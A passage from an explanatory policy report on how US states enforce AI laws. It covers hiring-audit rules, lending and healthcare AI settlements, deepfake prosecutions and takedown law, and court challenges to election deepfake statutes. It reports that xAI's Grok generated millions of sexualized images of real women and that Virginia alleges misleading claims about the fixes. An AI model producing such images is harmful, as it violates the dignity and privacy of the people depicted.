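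The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The lack of resources is a real constraint, since the department also handles many other consumer and workplace laws. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because the department received two complaints in two years and rarely investigates on its own, so it would have little evidence even if violations were common.

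The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, train staff, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

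### New leadership in 2026

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission during the Biden administration, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for investigations that depend on data. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas.

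With these resources, staff could fix many of the problems the auditors found. They could subpoena records showing how an employer used a tool's scores, and analysts could recalculate the impact ratios using the employer's actual cutoff. Staff could also ask companies that sell hiring software for a list of their New York City customers and check which customers have posted audits, without waiting for applicants to complain.

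The department now has to divide its attention between hiring tools and other priorities, including personalized pricing, hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and customer service chatbots. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), which would include Local Law 144. A bill introduced in the City Council in 2026 would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department, with its own director and complaint portal. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. A case against an employer that had published nothing would be the best evidence of a change in enforcement.

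### Cases under general law

States have meanwhile brought cases over automated decisions under existing laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations by Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell that its lending models and other practices violated consumer protection and fair lending laws. Since 2014, Earnest had used models in a three-stage process that rejected some applicants early under "knockout rules," according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

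The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) lists several allegations that required very different amounts of technical proof. One was that Earnest, the lender, used a knockout rule that automatically denied applications because of the applicant's immigration status. An investigator can prove this without statistics, using the rule and some evidence that Earnest applied it.

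The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. This too is fairly easy to prove, because an investigator can ask the company for its test results. Because the state treated the failure to test as a violation in itself, it did not have to show what a test would have found.

The hardest allegation to prove concerned a variable in the model, the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with identical incomes and credit records could get different results because they had attended different schools. The state said that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalized by this variable. To prove that, an analyst needs the lender's records of individual decisions and a way to identify or estimate each applicant's race, and must then compare approval rates and loan terms by race.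 To show that the variable was responsible, the analyst would ideally run the model again without it.

Earnest settled, so no court judged that analysis. The company agreed to stop using the school variable and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies on its use of AI, and to report regularly to the state. The office credited two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator with the case, and named no technologist or outside expert. Its consumer protection staff could apparently handle an algorithm case with their usual team, at least when some of the violations were written into the company's own rules.

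Texas's case against Pieces Technologies concerned the hallucination rate the company advertised to hospitals. The attorney general called its error rates "likely inaccurate," according to Healthcare Dive. To show that directly, the state would have had to compare a huge number of summaries with patients' records. But it could also ask how Pieces had arrived at its figure. If the figure meant severe errors per summary, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. An investigator who knows some statistics would not need to run the software to ask how many summaries Pieces had checked.

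The word "severe" was another difficulty, because the rate depends on which errors count as severe. Pieces said there was no industry-wide system for classifying such errors in hospital summaries, Alder reports in The HIPAA Journal. The settlement did not resolve the question of accuracy. Pieces paid nothing, but for five years it must either explain what its figures mean and how it calculated them or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*.

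### When companies decide whether the law covers them

Earnest and Pieces could not avoid these cases by saying that a person made the final decision, because consumer protection law applied to them anyway. Employers in New York City can make that argument more easily, because under the city's rules Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

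Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight in choosing whom to advance, and gives a work sample and a recruiter's rating 30 percent each. The second gives the score 30 percent and the other two 35 percent each. Only the first employer needs a bias audit, although the software may treat applicants the same way at both.

In practice each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, with a discretion that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered." Even an honest employer has reason to decide a close case in its own favor, because being covered means paying for an audit and publishing figures that could help someone sue it. An employer that decides it is not covered does nothing, and nobody outside the company learns that it made a decision.

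Other automated decision laws could have the same problem. Colorado's new law, for example, depends on whether software "materially influenced" a decision, and the company that made the decision holds most of the evidence.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place. This would make published audits much easier to find and stop employers from quietly replacing them, but it would not reveal which employers had decided they were exempt. To identify those employers, a law could require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement of how much weight it gives the score, even if it believes it is exempt. Investigators would then have a list of employers to check, and they could prove that a statement was false much more easily than they could prove that an audit was missing.

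## Enforcing deepfake laws

Deepfake laws are easier to enforce than most AI laws because the victim of a sexual deepfake usually knows that someone has wronged her, often knows who, and can go to the local police, whereas a tenant rejected by software may never find out why. They are also easier to pass, since legislators don't have to define how much a score must influence a decision for the law to apply, or create an office to read companies' reports. Many legislators have simply widened existing crimes. According to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, states have typically expanded their child exploitation laws to cover computer-generated material, and many specify that the law applies even if no real child was involved. MultiState contrasts lawmakers' success on deepfakes with their struggles over broader AI regulation.

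Most of these laws create crimes, so enforcing them falls to local police and county prosecutors. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' surveys, roughly half of local police departments have fewer than 10 full-time officers. A department that small may have one detective and probably has nobody who can examine a phone.

### Sexual images, elections and fraud

Forty-nine states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks elections and legislation (Ryan, 2026). Legislators enacted 87 percent of these laws in 2024 or later. States had enacted 58 bills in 2026 by late July, slightly fewer than the 64 enacted by the same point in 2025.

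Laws on sexual images are the most common. Forty-eight states had one by July 2026, and 36 had laws protecting both children and adults.

Thirty-three states have passed laws on political deepfakes, but those in Massachusetts and Hawaii are no longer in effect. That leaves 31, the number the National Conference of State Legislatures gave in June, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight of the 31 require a disclosure, so in many states a fabricated ad can keep running if it carries a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain election deepfakes even with a label. Prosecutors can safely use fewer laws than the count suggests. Judges have struck down one of California's, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that a judge has cast doubt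 on Montana's.

Deepfake fraud is much harder to count because police usually charge it as theft. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice to get money has committed theft whether or not the statute mentions AI. Some states have still added a specific crime, as Pennsylvania did in 2025, with heavier penalties for using a "digital forgery" to defraud someone. The statute doesn't solve detectives' main problem, which is that the caller may be overseas and the money may be gone within hours.

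Election cases pose a different problem because an ad can do its damage in the last week of a campaign, long before a prosecutor could bring a case. Candidates are turning to their own lawyers instead, as Walker (2026) describes in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*.

In the best-known prosecution over an election deepfake, New Hampshire quickly identified the person responsible but failed to convict him. In January 2024, thousands of the state's voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Within about two weeks, investigators had named the Texas company that placed the calls, with help from the phone industry's system for tracing illegal calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, then admitted that he had commissioned the recording. The state charged him under older laws on voter suppression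 and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

### From report to charge

Suppose a 15-year-old girl learns that boys at her school are passing around a nude picture of her. Someone made it by running a swim team photo through a "nudify" app, which replaces clothing with a realistic fake body.

A deepfake case involving a student can stall when adults don't report it to the police. Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania received a tip about AI nudes of students in November 2023, but the police did not learn of the images until the middle of 2024. That December, the district attorney charged two boys in juvenile court over 347 images and videos of 60 girls. The school needed a rule telling staff to call the police, because forensic skill could not have made up for the delay.

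Sometimes a platform finds the image first. Federal law requires a company with actual knowledge of apparent child sexual exploitation to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as San Francisco's city attorney explained in a letter to Meta (Chiu 2026). NCMEC can refer reports to law enforcement, including a national network of task forces on internet crimes against children. Adult victims have no equivalent system and depend on whichever police officer takes their report.

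Officers next need to preserve the evidence. A screenshot alone is weak because it may leave out the web address, the account name and the time. Officers also have to handle the image carefully, since forwarding a sexual picture of a child can be a crime. If a detective sends the platform a preservation letter, federal law requires it to keep its existing records for 90 days while she gets a court order. The letter takes a few minutes to write, but she has to know about it. If officers seize a phone, they should disconnect it at once so that nobody can erase it remotely.

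Police then have to work out who made the image, who may not be the person who posted it. In a school, students often tell them. If the account is anonymous, the detective asks the platform for the internet addresses used to log in, then asks the internet provider which customer was using each address at the time. Mobile carriers often put many customers behind one address, so the detective also needs the exact time and port number of each connection. Without them, the carrier may return hundreds of names.

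Investigators can usually get the name and billing details behind an account with a subpoena, but they need a warrant for the contents of messages. Large American companies have staff who answer these demands. The operator of a nudify site, however, may be abroad behind a shell company, and a request through a treaty can take many months. Without the operator's records, it is very hard to prove which site produced a picture. San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that such images carry no identifying marks linking them to a website.

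The suspect's phone is therefore usually the best evidence. An examiner searches it for the original swim team photo, the app, a payment, the finished image and the messages used to send it. She compares the files' digital fingerprints, called hashes, to show that the picture on the phone is the same file that classmates received. Examining the phone is the step that most needs a specialist, because it requires commercial software to get past the lock, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, and someone trained to explain the results in court. Small departments usually send phones to a state police laboratory or a regional task force and wait for the results.

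Finally, the prosecutor chooses a charge. She has to prove who made or shared the image and that the girl is recognizable. For an adult victim, she must also prove lack of consent and, in some states, an intent to harass. If the suspect is 14, a technologist can't help her decide whether to bring a charge under a child sexual abuse law written with adult predators in mind.

### Detection tools

Deepfake detection software matters less in these cases than one might expect. A victim knows that she never posed for the picture, and the original, such as a swim team photo, can show where her face came from. Many statutes also cover both real and synthetic images, so a suspect gains little by claiming that a picture is fake.

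Deepfake detection matters more when nobody can confirm what happened. For example, a politician may deny that a recording is real, or investigators may find pictures of a child they cannot identify and need to know whether the child is real and may need rescuing.

People are bad at detecting deepfakes. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies, led by Alexander Diel, put average human accuracy at about 56 percent, which was not significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Detection software does well in laboratories but much worse on material from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 paper, tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024 and found that their scores were 45 percent lower for images, 48 percent lower for audio and 50 percent lower for video than on older tests. Commercial tools did better but fell short of trained forensic analysts.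 Both studies predate today's image generators, whose output is probably harder to detect.

Even a good detector of AI-generated images would mislead police who relied on it alone. Suppose a unit seizes 1,000 abuse images, 100 of them AI-generated, and its detector is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds. It would flag 90 of the AI-generated images as fake, but also 90 of the 900 real ones. Half of its flags would be wrong, and each wrong flag could mean that nobody looks for a real child. Police can use such a tool to decide which images to examine first, but not to close a case.

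### What happened in known cases

There is no national count of deepfake prosecutions, and many cases against minors are resolved out of public view. Schools handle some cases without a court. In Beverly Hills, California, the school board expelled five eighth graders in March 2024, within weeks of discovering that they had made fake nude images of 16 classmates.

A case at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, ended in a sentence, though it involved a voice recording rather than a sexual image. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and went on leave. Detectives traced the recording to an email account, which records from Google and a phone company tied to the athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Police said he was retaliating because Eiswert was looking into his use of school money. Two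 outside forensic experts, one of them under contract to the FBI, found signs of AI or splicing in the audio. Police arrested Darien in April. A year later he accepted a plea deal without admitting guilt, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail for disrupting school operations.

The police found Darien with the same records they would use to trace an anonymous threat. Only the audio analysis required rare expertise, which the county got from outside experts. That works when a case has drawn national attention, but a department with an ordinary complaint can't expect a professor to help.

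Police have also arrested people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, notes that some of these arrests began with reports to NCMEC from the social network X. In those cases, a company with its own logs had done much of the identification before a detective began work.

### The Take It Down Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims a second route. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing nonconsensual intimate images, real or synthetic, took effect in May 2025, and its duties for platforms followed a year later, according to the privacy association IAPP. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, along with any copies they know to be identical. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this deadline, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (Orrick's *Nonconsensual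 Intimate Images Online* (2026)).

The act leaves state criminal laws in place. A federal prosecutor can charge someone who published a picture, and in some states a county prosecutor can charge someone for making one, even if nobody has published it. Neither prosecutors nor state attorneys general can fine a website under the act for missing the removal deadline. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims whose requests go unanswered can complain to the agency through a dedicated website.

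The federal deadline is now stricter than the one in Texas law, which gives websites 72 hours. The federal rule also gives one agency work that a state would struggle to do itself, since most large platforms have users everywhere and the agency can look for patterns in complaints from the whole country.

The two systems can interfere with each other, though. A victim wants the picture removed immediately, but the public page is evidence. Before the platform removes the picture, the victim or an officer should save the page, and the detective should send the preservation letter.

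The act's requirement to remove copies applies only to "identical" ones. A computer can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, but cropping a picture changes its hash completely. More tolerant matching methods exist, but a platform could obey the act using only exact matching and leave altered copies up.

In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudify websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The Take It Down Act may not cover such sites, because it applies to services that host users' content, and a tool that sends a picture to one customer and keeps nothing may not be such a service.

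### San Francisco and the "nudify" sites

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which together had more than 200 million visits in six months. Lawyers in his office proposed the suit after reading an article about teenage victims. California lets the city attorneys of its largest cities sue over unlawful business practices on behalf of the whole state.

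The hardest part was finding out who ran the sites, which took patient legal work with subpoenas more than engineering. Investigators contacted the search engines and payment companies that the operators relied on, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI*.

In June 2025 one defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and permanently stop operating sites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025)). By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court grants when a defendant never answers, against at least three more. It was still trying to serve one other defendant. Eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California." City Attorney Chiu gave these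 figures in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

Ten of those had already closed by June 2025, and only one more closed in the next eight months. A default judgment against a company overseas may also be impossible to collect, and an operator can open a new site under another name. Chiu has since turned to Apple and Google, which can't disappear that way. In July 2026 he demanded that they remove 13 apps from their stores, TechSpot reports. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools, but his investigators found that they could also make fake nudes or put a person's face on an explicit image. Staff can confirm this by installing the app and trying it.

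### The Grok investigations

Grok's maker was easy to find, but the chatbot posted too many sexualized images for any police force to investigate one at a time. Grok offered image editing to all users in December 2025, and people began using it to undress women in photographs on X. It posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 41 percent of them, about 1.8 million or 200,000 a day, were sexualized images of women, according to New York Times figures cited by the North Carolina Department of Justice.

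California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over Grok's sexual images on January 14, 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)) and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote to xAI, asking how it would stop Grok from making such images, remove the existing ones, act against users who had made illegal content, and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their pictures (D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). By then, xAI had introduced some restrictions, which appeared to reduce the number of sexualized images.

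Lawsuits came more slowly. Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies under state consumer protection laws on November 23 (Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and misled the public about their January fixes, because users could still make the images in a separate app and website. One of the companies, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it tightened its protections promptly and reports offenders to the police.

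The states needed little inside information to file, but they will need more to prove their cases. Their complaints draw heavily on news reporting, and Virginia's also cites the company's published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent." Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, so its lawyers must show how many there were, probably from the company's logs. They will also need someone who can say which safeguards were working on which day.

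Investigators testing Grok cannot ask it for a sexual image of a child to see whether it will produce one, because the result could itself be illegal. They can test it with photographs of consenting adult colleagues, but for children the state will depend on the company's records and on images that victims or police have already found.

### Punishing people, binding companies

| Who the law binds | What the state must prove | Technical work |
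|---|---|---|
| A person who makes or shares an image | This person did it, and the victim is recognizable | Account records and a phone examination, repeated for each suspect |
| A platform that hosts it | The platform got a valid request and missed the deadline | Saved pages and time stamps, and a search for copies |
| A company that supplies the tool | The tool could make such images, and often that the safeguards were inadequate | Repeated tests of software that keeps changing, plus internal records |

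Enforcing a removal deadline takes the least expertise, since a paralegal can compare the time a deepfake was reported with the time it was taken down. Cases against the makers of deepfake tools require the most, but one such case can prevent more harm than hundreds of arrests.

The work required to bring a case against a deepfake tool depends on the statute. In 2026 Minnesota passed the first state law to ban nudification technology itself, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use and a right for victims to sue (MPR News 2026). That maximum is 200 times the penalty per violation in Virginia's case. xAI sued to block the law, arguing in part that it has no "safe harbor" for companies that try in good faith to prevent misuse (Fortune 2026). A federal judge twice refused to block the law, but an appeals court temporarily blocked it in October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks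 Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

Minnesota's law has no safe harbor for companies that make good-faith efforts, which makes it harsher on companies and much easier for the state to enforce. The state's lawyers could build a case mainly on what the tool produced. If legislators added a safe harbor, the attorney general would have to judge whether a company's filters were reasonable for the technology of the time, and would need an engineer to answer the company's experts.

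## How courts handle AI statutes and AI evidence

A company can ask a judge to block a state's AI law, as xAI did in Minnesota. These challenges usually go to federal court because they rely on the US Constitution or a federal statute. The state's lawyers have to explain to the judge how the technology works, what harm it does and why a milder law would fail, so a state's technical capacity includes its lawyers' ability to defend a statute. State judges handle most other cases that involve AI, such as consumer protection suits and ordinary disputes in which one side claims the other's recording is fake.

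### Where judges get technical knowledge

Judges rely mainly on the experts each side hires. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, and similar rules in most states, the side that offers an expert has to show that the testimony rests on enough facts and reliable methods. Courts in New York, Illinois and a few other states instead apply a test of whether specialists generally accept the method, and new AI techniques may fail it. In 2024 a judge in Washington State, which uses this test, refused to admit a cellphone video that a murder defendant had enhanced with AI, because forensic video analysts did not accept the software.

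Judges can check some AI evidence without an expert. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust in New York, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his estimate of damages and could not recall what he had typed. The judge entered one question into Copilot on each of three court computers and got three slightly different answers, from about $948,000 to about $951,000.

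A judge can also appoint her own expert, usually at the parties' expense, but few do. A Federal Judicial Center survey in the early 1990s found that only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever appointed one. A neutral expert would be most useful in a case about a secret algorithm, where the company's expert knows the system well and the state's expert has seen only what the company handed over.

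People who are not parties to a case can submit written arguments, called amicus briefs, without being cross-examined. When California defended its election deepfake laws, the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) filed a brief against the state on appeal, as it had in the trial court. The state's supporters included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that wrote *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) with a Harvard Law School clinic. EPIC compared one of the laws to existing bans on impersonating officials but conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly." The judge quoted this concession in his ruling against the state.

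### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan," released a fake campaign ad in which an AI copy of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire." He labeled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it without the label, and Governor Gavin Newsom said it should be illegal. On September 17 Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the nonprofit law firm that represents him.

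The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who posted deepfakes. It covered digitally altered audio or video that would seem authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such content could sue. The law allowed satire only if it carried a disclaimer in a set format.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted testimony from the state's expert that political deepfakes can sway voters and lead some not to vote. But when a law restricts political speech because of its content, the state must also prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve its goal.

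Part of that proof was technical. California's expert testified that political deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract them. The plaintiffs' expert said fact-checking already works at scale, citing the chatbot Grok and X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. Mendez found that California had no substantial evidence that these alternatives would fail. A state could gather such evidence by, for example, measuring how many people see a deepfake before a correction appears.

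Better data would probably not have saved AB 2839, though. The law punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, so it favored some viewpoints over others. It let almost anybody sue, including people the deepfake had not harmed. Its disclaimer would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that requiring one on a parody "would kill the joke." He suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote, which lawyers could have drafted without an engineer's help.

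The state's lawyers also struggled to apply the definition. They had said earlier that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, but at oral argument they said only that one could argue either way about whether it was "materially deceptive." Mendez held that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

The second law, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million California users to answer a user's report of an election deepfake within 36 hours and to remove or label the content within 72. They also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find copies. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) argues that a moderator would need to know what the candidate had really said to tell whether a video was false, and that the 2026 elections had 866 candidates. The law also covered elected officials without defining them, which could mean several hundred thousand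 people nationwide. Candidates and officials could sue a platform for removing too little, but nobody could sue it under the law for removing too much.

One of X's examples would defeat any detection software because every word in it was genuine. In August 2024 the Harris campaign posted a five-second clip in which JD Vance seemed to admit that Republicans are anti-union. The clip ended just before he exempted himself and Donald Trump.

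Mendez struck down AB 2655 on a different ground. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability as publishers of what their users post. California argued that its law left platforms no editorial choice and so did not treat them as publishers. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that removing and labeling posts is what publishers do. Congress can create exceptions to Section 230, as it did in effect with the 48-hour deadline in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but states cannot. Other state takedown deadlines may therefore face the same challenge. X pointed out in its brief that the Section 230 problem was acknowledged in AB 2655's legislative history before the bill passed.

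The AB 2839 order lists one lawyer for California (a deputy attorney general), five for the plaintiffs, and five for NetChoice. X separately hired Floyd Abrams, one of the country's best-known First Amendment lawyers. More lawyers might not have changed the result, but a state that loses a constitutional case often has to pay the winner's legal fees as well as its own. California appealed in September 2025. The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and the appellees' briefs defend the ruling on AB 2655.

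### Minnesota's law

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent, in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law covers only content realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. A 2024 amendment extended the period covered, and a candidate who breaks the law now forfeits the nomination or office.

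Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator who had shared Musk's post of the Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Kohls could not sue because the law did not cover his videos. He had labeled them as parody, so no reasonable viewer would take them as fact. Franson had shared the video without a label and could sue. But she had waited more than 16 months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for, and the court said the delay justified refusing one.

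Minnesota argued that Franson could not sue because nobody would mistake the Harris video for real, even without a label. The court responded by quoting the state's own expert, who had testified that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. The state's justification for the law depended on deepfakes being convincing, which conflicted with its claim that this one was not. The state's lawyers might have noticed the conflict if they had checked each legal argument against the expert's testimony before filing.

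X Corp. filed its own suit in 2025. Judge Laura Provinzino paused its constitutional claims while the Kohls appeal went forward but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025) reported that in December she denied X an early win because it had not shown that the law was likely to harm it. The law punishes people who spread deepfakes with a guilty state of mind, and FindLaw explains that she saw no sign that X would do this. After the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the Kohls case, the trial court put that case on hold for possible coordination with X's. Neither case has produced a ruling on whether the law is constitutional, so the law remains in force.

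xAI's delay in suing also helped Minnesota defend its ban on nudification technology. Legislators enacted the ban on May 7, 2026, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before it took effect. In denying a preliminary injunction, the judge wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have moved faster, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). An earlier order in that case cited the trial court's ruling against Franson. Arguing delay takes good lawyers and no technical knowledge, but it helped the state only until the appeals court's order in October.

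Two other states have lost in court. Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee (The Washington Times, 2026). Montana's 2025 law bars AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election. A political committee had mailed AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). On the eve of the hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator decided that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the committee's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, 2026). A federal judge ruled for the committee the next month (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake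 election law violates First Amendment*).

| Law | Whom it binds | Result in the trial court | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who post or share deepfakes | State lost, August 2025 | Free speech, vagueness |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | State lost, August 2025 | Section 230 |
| Minnesota (2023) | People who spread deepfakes | No injunction, January 2025 | Delay |
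| Hawaii Act 191 | People who distribute deceptive election media | State lost, January 2026 | Free speech |
| Montana (2025) | People who distribute deceptive AI content | State lost, September 2026 | Free speech |

### The expert with invented citations

To oppose the injunction in the Kohls case, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed declarations from two experts, including Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not find an article Hancock had cited. He then admitted that he had drafted the declaration with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had invented two of the articles he cited, and he had named the wrong authors for a third.

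Ellison's office apologized and asked to file a corrected version. Judge Provinzino refused and excluded the whole declaration in January 2025. She wrote that including false citations "shatters" Hancock's credibility, Government Technology reported. She accepted that the state's lawyers had not known about them but reminded them of their "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what they file, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). She also wrote that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they checked its output, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* (2025). Other courts have dealt with similar problems, and Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) advises lawyers to review experts' reports as carefully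 as their own briefs.

Minnesota won the ruling despite the mistake because Provinzino decided it on Franson's delay. The mistake could have done much more harm in a full trial. Both of the state's experts had concluded that free speech is not enough to counteract deepfakes, which California failed to prove to Judge Mendez. A paralegal could have looked up every citation in the declaration in a few hours.

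### The challenge to Colorado's AI Act

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect. It argued that the law would force developers to change what their models say to suit the state's views, National Law Review reports, and it raised due process, equal protection and interstate commerce claims too. About two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

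Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the department's AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, under the president's December 2025 order, solely to challenge state AI laws. It is unclear whether the task force worked on the Colorado case. The department's announcement quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and does not mention the task force. The department did not immediately reply when Axios asked (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado's was the only state AI law that the president's order singled out, so the suit served the task force's purpose even if the task force did not work on it.

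No judge ruled the law invalid, though some headlines reported that a judge had blocked it. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might soon replace the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that his order protected companies from investigation and penalties for any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. It also gave xAI 28 days to file a new motion or an amended complaint, if needed, after Weiser issued final rules or legislators passed a replacement, which they did in May.

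The order left the technical dispute unresolved. The Justice Department said that laws like Colorado's force AI models "to produce false results." That may be true of some systems but not others. Suppose a lender drops a variable that penalizes applicants from certain colleges, as Earnest agreed to do in Massachusetts. The lender's forecasts get worse if the variable predicted default well, but barely change if it mostly repeated information already in the applicant's credit record. To decide, a judge would need an expert to run the model on real loans with and without the variable, and the state would have to find and pay that expert.

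Colorado had not budgeted for litigation against the federal government and Elon Musk's company xAI, a cost that fiscal notes do not usually include. Weiser also had little reason to defend a law that the governor wanted to replace. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as already skeptical of the law.

The replacement will probably be easier to defend because it relies on notice and disclosure and drops much of what the suit attacked. xAI lost an attempt to block another disclosure law, California's requirement that AI companies describe their training data. The company has appealed, and California is defending the law in the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

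### Testing suspected fakes

Most judges will encounter AI as evidence long before they hear a constitutional challenge to an AI statute. To admit a recording, the side offering it usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognizes the voice is often sufficient. A cloned voice can fool an honest witness, so this standard protects courts less than it used to.

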